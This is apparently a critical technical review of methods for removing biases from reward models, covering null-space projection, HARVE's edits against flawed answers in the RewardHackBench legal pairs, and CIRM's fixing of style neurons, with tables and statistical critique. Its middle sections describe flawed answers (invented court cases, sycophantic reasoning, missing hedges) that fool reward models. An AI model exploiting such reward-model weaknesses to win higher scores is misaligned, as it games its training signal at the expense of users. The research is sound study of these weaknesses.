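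Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_k(y | x) over the other models k

A positive Δs_m means the response is more predictable under m than under the panel. The team calculated Δs_m for ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on 4,800 responses to real users' prompts, then computed its rank correlation with each reward model's scores.

The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 in all five reward models. The largest individual correlation was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's rewards and Δs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It accounts for about 14% of the variance in reward ranks (0.37 squared), compared with about 1% for a typical correlation of 0.1.

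Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the highest correlation in all five reward models, including DeBERTa and the two built on Llama, so reward models don't seem to mainly favour the model they were built from. Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation was 0.06 for Qwen3-8B, which belongs to its own base family, and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

This behavioural measure uses only texts, likelihoods and rewards, so it can't show how a reward model represents style. It also doesn't hold quality constant. If good answers are relatively more predictable to strong language models than to weak ones, even an ideal reward model would correlate positively with the strong ones. The Skywork models fit this explanation in part, since all three have negative correlations for the older Llama 2 models. Fein and colleagues got similar results with other panels, averages and length normalizations, but none of these checks controls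 for quality. A better test would have several models rewrite the same answer and compare the rewards for the rewrites.

They also argue that a simple linear probe cannot remove this sensitivity. They don't report trying one, and for the average correlation the claim is too strong. Let c be the vector of covariances between each entry of the last hidden state and Δs_m. For a linear head,

Cov(r, Δs_m) = w·c

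Scaling c to length 1 and nulling it makes this covariance zero on the responses used to compute c, however complex the style is. With ten language models, an engineer could null up to ten such directions. It is still unclear whether the correction works on new responses and how much it reduces the reward for quality.

### Iterative null-space projection

To support their division into simple and complex biases, Fein and colleagues counted directions with a method from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. Iterative null-space projection works in rounds:

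1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Null the classifier's direction in every hidden state.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited hidden states and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word embeddings, vectors that represent single words. Before removal, a linear classifier could tell male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0% because the method removes only what a linear classifier can use.

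The number of rounds an iterative removal method needs doesn't show how many directions a property needs. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed linear gender information as well with one difference-of-means projection as the iterative method did in 10 to 15 rounds. By the theorem in *LEACE*, one such projection is enough to linearly remove any yes-or-no property from the data used to compute it.

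The two methods differ because the direction that best separates two groups need not be the difference between their averages. Suppose the averages differ by (1, 1), and within each group the two entries are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 9. The best linear classifier weights the entries 1 and 1/9, because the second is noisier, and reaches an AUC of 0.77. Removing the classifier's direction leaves most of the difference in the second entry, and a new classifier still reaches 0.58. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead would have lowered the AUC to 0.50. A high AUC after one round of removal can therefore come from uneven noise as well as from a property that needs several directions.

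### Simple and complex biases

Fein and colleagues classify sycophancy and model style as high-complexity biases, and length, hedging and position as low-complexity biases, which they expect a linear edit to correct. They ran one round of removal on the final-layer hidden states and measured the AUC of a logistic classifier before and after.

| Reward model | Length | Hedging | Position | Sycophancy types | Style |
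|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 → 0.608 | 0.812 → 0.525 | 0.653 → 0.516 | 0.491 → 0.534 | 0.732 → 0.537 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 → 0.509 | 1.000 → 0.546 | 0.888 → 0.539 | 0.606 → 0.378 | 0.659 → 0.536 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 → 0.587 | 0.869 → 0.524 | 0.642 → 0.516 | 0.613 → 0.489 | 0.669 → 0.621 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 → 0.655 | 0.931 → 0.561 | 0.935 → 0.524 | 0.771 → 0.455 | 0.723 → 0.535 |
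| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 → 0.770 | 1.000 → 0.516 | 0.889 → 0.511 | 0.566 → 0.511 | 0.850 → 0.534 |

Length in AllenAI-Llama-8B fits the idea of a simple bias well, since one round of removal lowered the AUC from 0.996 to 0.509. Hedging fits it in every model. But one round also lowered the AUC for style to between 0.534 and 0.621, closer to chance than length in most models. If the AUC left after one round measured complexity, length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, at 0.770, would be the most complex entry in the table.

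The starting AUC separates the two classes better, but not cleanly. Style starts between 0.659 and 0.850, and position starts below that range in DeBERTa and Skywork-Llama-8B. A low starting AUC could also mean either that the model encodes the property nonlinearly or that it hardly encodes it at all, and only a nonlinear probe could help tell which. The paper doesn't specify which two groups of responses the style classifier had to separate, so it is hard to know what the style AUCs measure.

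The sycophancy column compares agreement with wrong suggestions to agreement with right ones, whereas the direction removed in the nulling experiment ran from disagreement to agreement. Fein and colleagues suggest in the text that sycophancy has a redundant encoding with several pathways, but in the results caption they say that both types of agreement share a common direction. The second interpretation of the column fits the low starting values better. Agreement itself would then be a simple feature, and the difficulty would be that the final hidden state doesn't clearly mark which agreement is mistaken.

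AUCs below 0.5 after removal, such as 0.378 in AllenAI-Llama-8B, don't support a redundant encoding either, because a redundant signal would keep the AUC above chance. An AUC below 0.5 means the classifier learned a pattern that was reversed in the examples used to score it, which is more likely to come from noise.

Even the low starting values may understate what the models represent. The classifier pools answers to different questions, and differences between questions can hide a consistent difference between right and wrong answers to the same question. A reward model can rank answers correctly using only the difference within each question. Training the classifier on h_A − h_B for pairs of answers to the same question would remove most of the variation between questions.

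A better test of whether a linear edit suits a bias is how much useful signal it removes. Removing hedging from Skywork-Llama-8B also removed most of the score gap between good and bad responses, so a linear edit does not suit hedging in every model. It suits agreement even less, because agreement is often associated with correctness.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves a general limit for such cases. Suppose an edit makes agreement linearly unreadable among right answers and also among wrong ones. The average hidden states of agreeing and disagreeing answers then differ by

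β(m_right − m_wrong)

where m_right and m_wrong are the averages for right and wrong answers, and β is the share of agreeing answers that are right minus the same share for disagreeing answers. To hide agreement across the whole dataset as well, this difference must be zero. Unless β is already zero, that makes m_right equal to m_wrong and destroys the linear signal for correctness.

The paper instead removes only the differences within each class. On chest X-ray embeddings, this recovered most of the main-task accuracy that ordinary erasure had lost. For a reward model, an engineer would compute one agreement direction among right answers and another among wrong answers, then null both. This requires correctness labels, but it avoids treating agreement as bad just because some of it is wrong, or as good because most of it is right. The two directions could still overlap with correctness,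 so the engineer would also need to check accuracy on prompts without user suggestions.

Retraining can also target biases that linear edits cannot remove. Li et al. (2026), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, designed a training method for biases with nonlinear correlations. They report that it reduces length, sycophancy and format biases and improves the policies trained with the resulting reward models.

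## Polished but wrong answers: splitting an error direction into style and the rest

The edits for length, hedging and agreement each began with a feature researchers had named in advance, whereas Liu, Bo and colleagues began with the reward model's mistakes. Their method, HARVE, finds pairs in which the model scores a flawed answer above a good one, computes the average shift in the last hidden state from good to flawed, and reduces the reward head's weight on that direction. They also split each error direction into a style part and a remainder and removed the two separately. If style causes these mistakes, removing the style part should correct most of them.

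### Flawed answers of the same length

Their benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one, in 13 categories that fall into five groups.

| Group | What is wrong with the flawed answers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-form mimicry | Invented court cases; heavier legal jargon; extra citations that don't support the point | 284 |
| Broken reasoning | One element of a legal test is missing; the burden of proof is on the wrong party | 200 |
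| Sycophantic | Reasoning bent towards the outcome the user wants; disclaimers in place of an answer; no hedges where the law is uncertain | 300 |
| Off-topic | A fluent answer to a different question or instruction | 226 |
| Style over substance | Confident factual errors; subtle errors; fluent answers that ignore the instruction | 193 |

The surface-form, reasoning and sycophancy pairs are all about law. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older test of whether a grader can tell which answer follows an instruction.

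In the legal pairs, the flawed answer keeps roughly the length, structure and tone of the good one. It averages 1% more words, so a preference for long answers can't explain many of the mistakes. Token counts differ more, because citations break into many short tokens. In the training pairs, answers with invented cases average 44 more tokens than the good answers with Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's tokenizer.

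Some flawed answers, such as those in the jargon pairs, are not wrong. They keep the good answer's legal conclusion and only make the wording heavier, so these pairs test taste in style. The burden-of-proof pairs change almost only the content. Some pairs also differ in more ways than their label suggests. In the published example, a tenant with mold and unreliable heating asks which defences to raise and what steps to take. The flawed answer cites an invented Pennsylvania case, but it also drops most of the practical steps, such as responding to the court on time. A reward model could score the good answer higher for either reason.

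### From mistakes to an edited head

Liu, Bo and colleagues set aside 20% of the legal pairs for computing directions, 10% for tuning and 70% for testing. For each reward model, they then follow four steps:

1. Pick the three or four legal categories in which the model does worst on the training pairs. These are its target categories.
2. In each target category k, keep only the fooled pairs, in which the model scores the flawed answer higher.
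3. Average the shift h_flawed − h_good over the fooled pairs and scale it to length 1. This gives the error direction v_k.
4. Find orthogonal axes for the space that the error directions span, and subtract α times the head's component in that space.

The last step gives the same scores as nulling the error directions with strength α in the final hidden state. It multiplies the head's weight on each of these directions by 1 − α. At α = 2.5, the value the team chose for RM-Mistral-7B, a preference for an error direction becomes a penalty 1.5 times as strong.

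Missing elements and missing hedges were target categories for all eight reward models. The result for hedges fits the preference for unhedged statements that Fein and colleagues measured on school and exam questions.

### What the edit improved

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the good answer higher, before and after the edit. The RM-Bench column is an average over five domains of the hard split.

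| Reward model | α | Target categories | Other categories | Style over substance | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 79.3 → 79.8 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 79.8 → 77.2 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 83.9 → 83.4 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
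| RM-Mistral-7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 71.5 → 73.6 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 75.7 → 76.7 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 84.5 → 79.8 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 88.1 → 83.4 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

Liu, Bo and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on the target categories, and a lead of 13.7 points over the better of two fine-tuning baselines. The accuracies they publish for the individual models give larger figures, 24.0 and 16.6 points. The gain is large by either count, and they measured it on test pairs they had not used to compute the directions.

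The lead over fine-tuning would probably have been smaller if the models had been fine-tuned for longer. The team fine-tuned each model on the 157 legal training pairs mixed with either 471 or 785 general preference pairs, with the reward head frozen. Training took only about 118 or 177 updates in batches of 16, at a low learning rate. Both mixtures contained the same legal pairs, but the larger one did better on the target categories in seven models and equally well in the eighth, probably because it gave the models more updates.

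Accuracy on the other categories fell in three of the eight models, though the team writes that it improved in all of them. Out of about 690 pairs, GRM-Llama-3B lost 3, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B lost 11 and InternLM2-20B lost 13. These losses are small, but fine-tuning on the larger mixture improved accuracy on the other categories in every model.

None of the LLMBar pairs were used to compute the error directions, so they test how far the edit transfers beyond law. Accuracy on the off-topic pairs rose by 5.7 points on average. Accuracy on the style-over-substance pairs, which come closest to testing whether polish hides errors, fell by 1.1 points on average. It fell in four models, rose in three and stayed the same in one. In the two models with the largest losses, the number of correctly judged pairs fell by 9 out of 193. The directions seem to capture something that legal errors share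 with off-topic answers, but not a general tendency to prefer fluent wrong answers.

On RM-Bench's hard split, accuracy rose in seven models and by 5.3 points on average. RM-Mistral-7B accounts for about half of the total gain. The changes also varied by domain. In GRM-Llama-3B, accuracy on chat rose from 31.8% to 64.3%, while accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. Liu, Bo and colleagues considered RM-Bench accuracy when they chose α, so RM-Bench isn't a fully independent test.

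A gain on the hard split alone is also weak evidence of better judgement, since a model can get it just by scoring plain answers higher. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet retrained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on reweighted preference pairs. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard split and fell by 14.0 on the easy one, so the average over all splits barely changed. The effect was more extreme when Sun and colleagues subtracted the mean formatting difference in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which left the model strongly preferring plain text. Liu, Bo and colleagues report only the hard split for HARVE. With α above 1, part of its gain could be a new preference for plain answers, and accuracy on the easy split would show how much.

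### Why fooled pairs always point towards reward

Liu, Bo and colleagues justify keeping only fooled pairs by comparing two versions of each error direction. The cosine between the direction and the reward head was −0.05 on average when they averaged all training pairs in a target category, and +0.24 when they averaged only fooled pairs. They conclude that fooled pairs better isolate what the reward model rewards when it makes a mistake.

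But the positive sign follows from the way they selected the pairs. A pair counts as fooled exactly when

w·(h_flawed − h_good) > 0

The error direction is a scaled sum of these shifts, so w·v_k must be positive whatever the flaw is, and all 31 directions in the study do have a positive cosine with the head. The cosine also rises most where the filter removes the most pairs. GRM-Llama-3B preferred the flawed answer in all 20 training pairs with missing hedges, so the filter removed none and the cosine stayed at 0.33. InternLM2-20B preferred it in only 3 of the 20 jargon pairs, and removing the other 17 raised the cosine from −0.50 to +0.32.

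Selecting only the fooled pairs could by itself produce a cosine as large as 0.24. Suppose the shifts in 20 pairs are random and favour neither answer. About 10 will be fooled, and in those the flawed answer will lead by 0.8 standard deviations on average. If the shifts vary equally in 4,096 dimensions, the average shift of the 10 fooled pairs has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the head. If most of the variation lies in 100 dimensions, including the head's, the cosine is about 0.25.

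Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this circular analysis. A researcher selects data by a criterion tied to the outcome and then measures that outcome on the same data, so noise that happened to help with selection inflates the result. They recommend separate data for selection and testing. The comparison of cosines doesn't meet this standard, but HARVE's accuracy gains do, and directions made of pure noise could not have produced those gains.

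Filtering examples can change the direction computed from them, even when the filter doesn't select on the outcome itself. *Genesis Steering* (2026) describes a test with directions between examples of refusal and compliance. The researchers computed one direction from a whole pool of examples, others from random thirds of the pool, and others from thirds chosen by a score for how likely an example is to have been in the model's training data. In the language model Tülu-3-8B, the median cosine similarity to the full pool's direction was between 0.966 and 0.999 for the random thirds, but between 0.886 and 0.983 for the selected thirds.

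The distortion can be much larger when a method searches for directions with a strong effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026) had a small language model complete film reviews with a positive or negative word. They trained a direction so that copying it from one review's final hidden state into another's would change the answer. This copying moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. Training the direction to match the effect of the full replacement removed most of the excess.

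Keeping only fooled pairs is still sensible for HARVE. Where the average over all pairs has a negative w·v_k, the head already penalizes the typical flaw, and nulling that direction would raise the scores of flawed answers. The filter avoids this, but the direction then represents the flaw as it appears in fooled pairs, along with anything else that raised the scores of those flawed answers.

Fewer pairs also make the direction noisier. The 31 directions come from 3 to 20 fooled pairs each, with an average of 9, and four of them use only 3. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance from sampling one side of a difference of means is inversely proportional to the number of samples. By that rule, a direction from 3 pairs has almost seven times the variance of one from 20. Yet HARVE scales every error direction to length 1 and removes each equally.

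To separate the effect of the flaw from the effect of selection, an engineer could run the same procedure on pairs of equally good answers, with one answer in each pair labeled "flawed" at random. If the resulting edit also raised accuracy on the target categories, the gain would not depend on anything specific to the errors. Liu, Bo and colleagues compare HARVE only with fine-tuning.

### A style direction made from long and short answers

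To measure how much of an error direction is style, the team built a style direction s from the good answers outside the target categories. They subtracted the average hidden state of the shortest quarter of these answers from that of the longest quarter. They describe s as a mixture of length, elaboration, vocabulary and confidence.

This procedure does not hold content constant. The long and short answers respond to different questions, and a longer correct answer may cover more points or address a harder problem, so the direction s probably contains substance as well as presentation. The jargon pairs would give a cleaner style direction because they change the wording but keep the legal conclusion.

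The cosine between s and the error directions averages 0.40, far higher than is typical for two random directions. However, a cosine of 0.40 means that only 16% of an error direction's squared length lies along s.

Liu, Bo and colleagues argue that s isn't simply length. Across the training pairs, the difference between the two answers along s has an average correlation of only 0.20 with their difference in tokens. But that average includes categories in which the two answers hardly differ in length, which leaves little variation to correlate with s. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the correlation is 0.74 for the pairs with invented cases, which differ by 44 tokens on average, and −0.02 for the missing-hedge pairs, most of which differ by five tokens or fewer.

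The pairs with a missing legal element are better evidence for their view. The flawed answers in these pairs average about 3 tokens fewer than the good ones, yet the error direction still points towards long answers in every model. In InternLM2-1.8B, its cosine with s is 0.79. Something other than token count must link the two directions. Selection may contribute, because a model that scores long, thorough answers highly would have both directions pointing towards reward.

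### Removing the parts and the whole

Each error direction splits into a part along s and a remainder at right angles to it:

v = a s + c u, with a = v·s and c = √(1 − a²)

Here u is the remainder scaled to length 1. For a = 0.40, c is 0.917. In separate edits, the team removed s alone, the remainders alone, and the full error directions. The table shows how many percentage points each edit added to accuracy on the target categories.

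| Reward model | Mean cosine with s | Style part | Remainder | Full direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.51 | −3.99 | +5.95 | +27.89 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.65 | −15.36 | +3.93 | +19.64 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 0.46 | +8.58 | +2.80 | +27.26 |
| Skywork-Llama-3B | 0.44 | +1.09 | +6.93 | +10.91 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.20 | +3.52 | +5.14 | +13.00 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-8B | 0.27 | −2.05 | +7.66 | +13.77 |
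| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | +1.36 | +1.80 | +12.24 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.17 | +0.36 | +8.34 | +8.68 |
| Mean | 0.40 | −0.81 | +5.32 | +16.67 |

Removing style causes a slight average loss only because of InternLM2-1.8B; without that model, the average is a gain of 1.27 points. Removing s also lowered InternLM2-1.8B's score outside the target categories by 11.16 points, so s seems to carry much of the information that identifies good answers in that model. In GRM-Llama-3B, by contrast, removing s helped three times as much as removing the remainder.

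The full direction's gain of 16.67 points is far more than the 4.51 that the two parts add up to. Liu, Bo and colleagues call this "super-additive" and conclude that the mistakes arise from directions that interact. But the reward head is linear, which leaves no room for an interaction in the scores. Take a flawed answer that differs from the good one by exactly the average shift, m times v. At full strength, the three edits reduce its lead by

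- style part: (w·s)(s·mv) = ma(w·s)
- remainder: (w·u)(u·mv) = mc(w·u)
- full direction: (w·v)(v·mv) = m(w·v) = ma(w·s) + mc(w·u)

The first two reductions add up exactly to the third. This also holds for each target category's average shift when an edit removes several error directions at once, because s and the remainders together span a space that contains all of those directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a more general version, in which the effects of orthogonal parts add up approximately even in a nonlinear network.

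Accuracy gains don't have to add up in this way, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Suppose the flawed answer leads by 1 point in every pair, with the style part adding 0.4 to its lead, the remainder adding 0.7, and other directions subtracting 0.1. Removing either part alone leaves the flawed answer ahead, but removing the full direction takes away 1.1 points and reverses every pair. The accuracy gains are then 0, 0 and 100 percentage points, even though the effects on the scores are additive. In InternLM2-20B, the accuracy gains do add up almost exactly, with a total of 8.70 percentage points for the two parts and 8.68 for the full direction.

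Counting winners probably doesn't explain the whole excess. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, InternLM2-1.8B and FsfairX-LLaMA3-8B, removing s lowered accuracy, which suggests that s had been helping the good answers. If so, under the formulas, removing the remainder should reduce the flawed answer's lead more than removing the full direction does. But in all three models, removing the remainder improved accuracy much less than removing the full direction did.

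One possible reason is the remainder's length, which is c before scaling. If the team nulled the remainder without first scaling it to length 1, the edit would have had only c² of its full effect. That is 84% for the average cosine, but only 29% for InternLM2-1.8B's user-aligned category, where the cosine is 0.84. HARVE's usual projection step would avoid this problem because it depends only on the directions removed, not their lengths. The paper and its appendix don't specify whether this experiment used that step, or the value of α. The full direction gained about 7 points less than the tuned edit, so α was probably 1.

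Variation between pairs offers another explanation. Real pairs don't all shift along v, and the test includes pairs that the model already ranked correctly, which the team left out when it computed v. Let t = c s − a u, which lies in the plane of s and u at right angles to v. For any shift d from the good answer to the flawed one,

(w·s)(s·d) + (w·u)(u·d) = (w·v)(v·d) + (w·t)(t·d)

The two separate edits therefore also remove whatever t contributes, while the full edit leaves it in place. If t favours the good answers, the separate edits will do less than the full one even if style and error don't interact. This could well be true of InternLM2-1.8B, where removing s did so much harm. One could measure how much t matters by removing s and all the remainders in one edit, and reporting the average change in the reward gap alongside the change in accuracy.

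## Fixing the neurons that track length, bold text and exclamation marks

Nulling and HARVE act on the last hidden state or the reward head. CIRM, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), instead edits individual neurons throughout the network. It looks for neurons whose activations rise or fall with a style feature and holds each of them at a constant value while the model scores a response. If the model's preference for the feature depends on those neurons, the preference should disappear from the scores.

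### From five counts to a set of neurons

CIRM covers five features that a short program can measure, including bold text and exclamation marks. Reward models easily learn to prefer such features. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that a reward model can develop a strong format bias even when biased examples make up less than 1% of its training data.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench and record every neuron's activation at the last token.
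2. For each feature, compute the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and the amount of the feature in the response.
3. Select the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest.
4. When scoring new responses, replace the activations of the selected neurons with their medians over the 500 examples.

Shinoda and colleagues tested two reward models. GRM-gemma2-2B (GRM) has 2 billion parameters, and FsfairX is the model based on Llama 3 that Liu, Bo and colleagues also edited with HARVE. The table shows how many neurons CIRM fixes in each.

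| Feature | Measure | GRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Characters | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Paragraphs | Double line breaks | 10,000 | 200 |
| Overlap | Share of the response's tokens that also occur in the prompt | 1,000 | 200 |
| Exclamation marks | Count | 400 | 100 |
| Bold text | Double asterisks | 100 | 400 |
| Total | | 21,500 (1.7%) | 1,900 (0.085%) |

"Neuron" here covers more than the hidden units of the MLP sublayers. The team counts about 70,000 neurons per layer in FsfairX, but each MLP sublayer has only 14,336 hidden units, so the count must also include the outputs of most other components. This means several neurons can carry the same signal.

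An automated search chose k separately for each feature from seven values between 50 and 5,000. It tried 100 of the 16,807 possible combinations, using the same 500 examples. For length and paragraphs in GRM, it chose the largest value allowed, so a search that allowed larger values might have fixed more neurons.

### Total effect and controlled direct effect

Shinoda and colleagues justify the edit with a causal graph. A response x affects the score r by two routes. One goes through m, the activations of the selected neurons, and the other goes through the rest of the network. The ordinary score gap between two responses includes both routes, and the team calls it the total effect:

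TE = r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂))

CIRM gives the selected neurons the same values m* for both responses, which leaves only the second route:

CDE = r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

This is a controlled direct effect, which Judea Pearl defines in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) as the effect of one variable on another with a third held at a chosen value.

Suppose the score is the sum of a content term and one style neuron. A plain right answer has content 2 and style 1, so it scores 3. A polished wrong answer has content 1 and style 3, so it scores 4. If the style neuron is fixed at 2 for both, the right answer scores 4 and the wrong one scores 3.

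The example works because the neuron carries only style and no other part of the network carries style, but the formula doesn't guarantee either condition. If length also affects the score through neurons that CIRM didn't select, the controlled direct effect still includes a preference for length. If the selected neurons also respond to correctness, fixing them removes some credit for correct answers. Any set of neurons, even a random one, has a controlled direct effect, so the causal graph can't show that CIRM picked the right ones.

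The choice of constant can also change the gap in a deep network, because later layers combine the fixed neurons with other activations. It makes no difference in the example, where the score is a simple sum. The team also tried setting the neurons to zero and copying one response's activations into the run on the other (the natural direct effect), but kept medians because they gave the best results on reward model benchmarks. Accuracy therefore influenced both the number of neurons fixed and their values.

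### Correlation as a way to choose neurons

A correlation with length, like a difference-of-means direction, can reflect something else that long answers tend to have, such as more detail. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this kind of error on FsfairX by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. FsfairX gives lower scores to text with typos, so a comparison of average scores suggested that opening vowels also lowered the score.

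Like Bharadwaj and colleagues, they instead compare two rewritten versions of each response, one with the attribute changed and one with it changed back. Both versions lose the typos, so the measured effect of opening vowels was close to zero. In several reward models, including FsfairX, they measured a much smaller effect of length than the simple comparison had suggested.

CIRM's correlations come from natural responses, so they have the same weakness as the simple comparison. With pairs of rewrites, a researcher could select neurons more strictly by looking for those whose activations change whenever the length changes and the content stays the same.

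Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that what a probe can read from single neurons also differs from what the model uses. *CRANE* (2026) raises the same objection in research on neurons that respond to particular languages, which is where CIRM gets its selection rule.

### Mostly early layers

To locate style signals, Shinoda and colleagues plotted the 500 highest and 500 lowest neuron correlations for each feature by layer. In most cases, these neurons are concentrated in the early layers of both models. The exception is the overlap feature in FsfairX. The team attributes this to summarization data in the model's training set, where good responses reuse many words from the prompt.

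The early location matches where Sun and colleagues found Markdown features, even though CIRM's correlations cover the whole network rather than only the first ten layers. Sun and colleagues also average over the tokens of a response, while CIRM uses only the last one. The two methods agree despite these differences, which is good evidence that simple formatting is easiest to read early in the network.

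Most length neurons are in the query projections, which turn a token's hidden state into a query that determines which other tokens it attends to. Neurons for the other features are often in the up and gate projections, which expand the hidden state inside the MLP sublayer. These two projections contain about 40% of the neurons in FsfairX, so even a random selection would include many of them. Query projections contain only about 6%, so it is more notable that most length neurons are there.

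Shinoda and colleagues explain the length result by noting that the last token's query can attend to the whole text. But the model computes that query from the last token's own hidden state, before attention in that layer is applied, so any length information in the query must have come through attention in an earlier layer. The query projection may just be one place where that information is easy to detect.

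Early neurons may also rank highest because they track little else. A later neuron that responds to both length and accuracy would correlate less with length but could affect the score more. Fixing the neurons in one layer at a time and scoring pairs of responses that differ only in style would show which layers contribute to the style preference.

The edit may also be less effective because these neurons are in early layers. CIRM measures neurons at the last token, and if it fixes them only there, later layers may copy the style information back from other tokens.

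### Small changes on the benchmarks

The paper opens with an example about why leaves change colour. FsfairX gave −3.0312 to a long answer containing an invented "autumn hormone" and −3.0468 to a short correct one. After the edit, the scores were −3.1250 and −3.0625, so the correct answer scored higher. But the original gap was about 1/64, the smallest possible difference between scores of this size in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. The two answers were practically tied, and almost any edit could have reversed their order.

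The team ran larger tests on the RewardBench pairs it had set aside. The most relevant pairs are those in which the better answer has less of a feature, because preferring that feature leads to mistakes on them. The table gives the pair counts that fit the published percentages.

| Feature | Pairs | GRM, before → after | FsfairX, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,210 | 89.34% → 89.42% (+1 pair) | 77.93% → 78.02% (+1 pair) |
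| Paragraphs | 279 | 90.68% → 89.61% (−3 pairs) | 75.63% → 74.91% (−2 pairs) |
| Overlap | 257 | 89.88% → 90.27% (+1 pair) | 82.49% → 83.27% (+2 pairs) |
| Exclamation marks | 97 | 85.57% → 85.57% (none) | 71.13% → 72.16% (+1 pair) |
| Bold text | 3 | 100% → 100% (none) | 66.67% → 66.67% (none) |

No net change is larger than three pairs. Shinoda and colleagues report that CIRM improved accuracy for length, overlap and exclamation marks, but gains of one or two pairs could easily be due to chance. Three pairs are too few to test anything about bold text.

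The team compared CIRM with two corrections that use only the length of a response. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character. The length-trend correction, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), predicts each response's score from the scores of other responses of similar length, then subtracts the prediction. This correction assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, so it carries the same risk as ArmoRM's verbosity correction.

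When the better answer was shorter, the length penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.93% to 85.12%, and the length-trend correction raised it to 85.95%. When the better answer was longer, both methods lowered accuracy from 95.14% to 93.45%. CIRM raised accuracy by about one pair in each group. Shinoda and colleagues present this as avoiding the usual trade-off between the two groups, but CIRM changed so few outcomes that it had little chance to cause one.

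RM-Bench gives a clearer comparison:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.68% | 71.47% | 45.68% |
| GRM with CIRM | 86.18% | 71.87% | 47.59% |
| GRM with length penalty | 84.00% | 71.56% | 51.25% |
| GRM with length-trend correction | 69.52% | 70.20% | 66.96% |
| FsfairX | 88.43% | 75.74% | 49.82% |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 88.95% | 75.74% | 49.04% |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 82.39% | 77.11% | 59.55% |
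| FsfairX with length-trend correction | 59.64% | 74.13% | 80.07% |

CIRM slightly narrowed the gap between the easy and hard splits in GRM, as intended, from 41.0 to 38.6 points, but widened it in FsfairX from 38.6 to 39.9. HARVE had raised FsfairX's score on the hard split by 3.9 points. Sun and colleagues removed ten sparse-autoencoder features from a model related to GRM and also built on Gemma 2 2B, which raised its score on the hard split by 5.7 points and lowered its score on the easy split by 4.3.

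The length-trend correction works very differently in the two models. In GRM it nearly closes the gap between the splits and costs only 1.3 points on the normal one. In FsfairX it goes too far and leaves the model with a strong preference for short, plain answers. One possible reason is that it estimates a single trend from responses to many prompts, which can differ from the trend among answers to the same prompt.

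Shinoda and colleagues suggest that CIRM failed to help FsfairX on the hard split because it edited too few neurons. But the search selected 1,900 neurons when it could have selected up to 50,000. Either it missed better settings in its 100 attempts, or larger edits lowered accuracy on the 500 examples, which would happen if the additional neurons also carried information about quality.

### Policies trained on the edited rewards

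The results look better after training. For each of about 60,000 prompts, the team took five responses from a chat model and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. They then trained the chat model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. In MT-Bench, GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10. Each cell lists the results with the unedited reward model, CIRM and the length-trend correction, in that order.

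| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Plain win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 37.53 / 41.89 / 39.77 | 47.47 / 50.13 / 47.59 | 7.45 / 7.53 / 7.58 |
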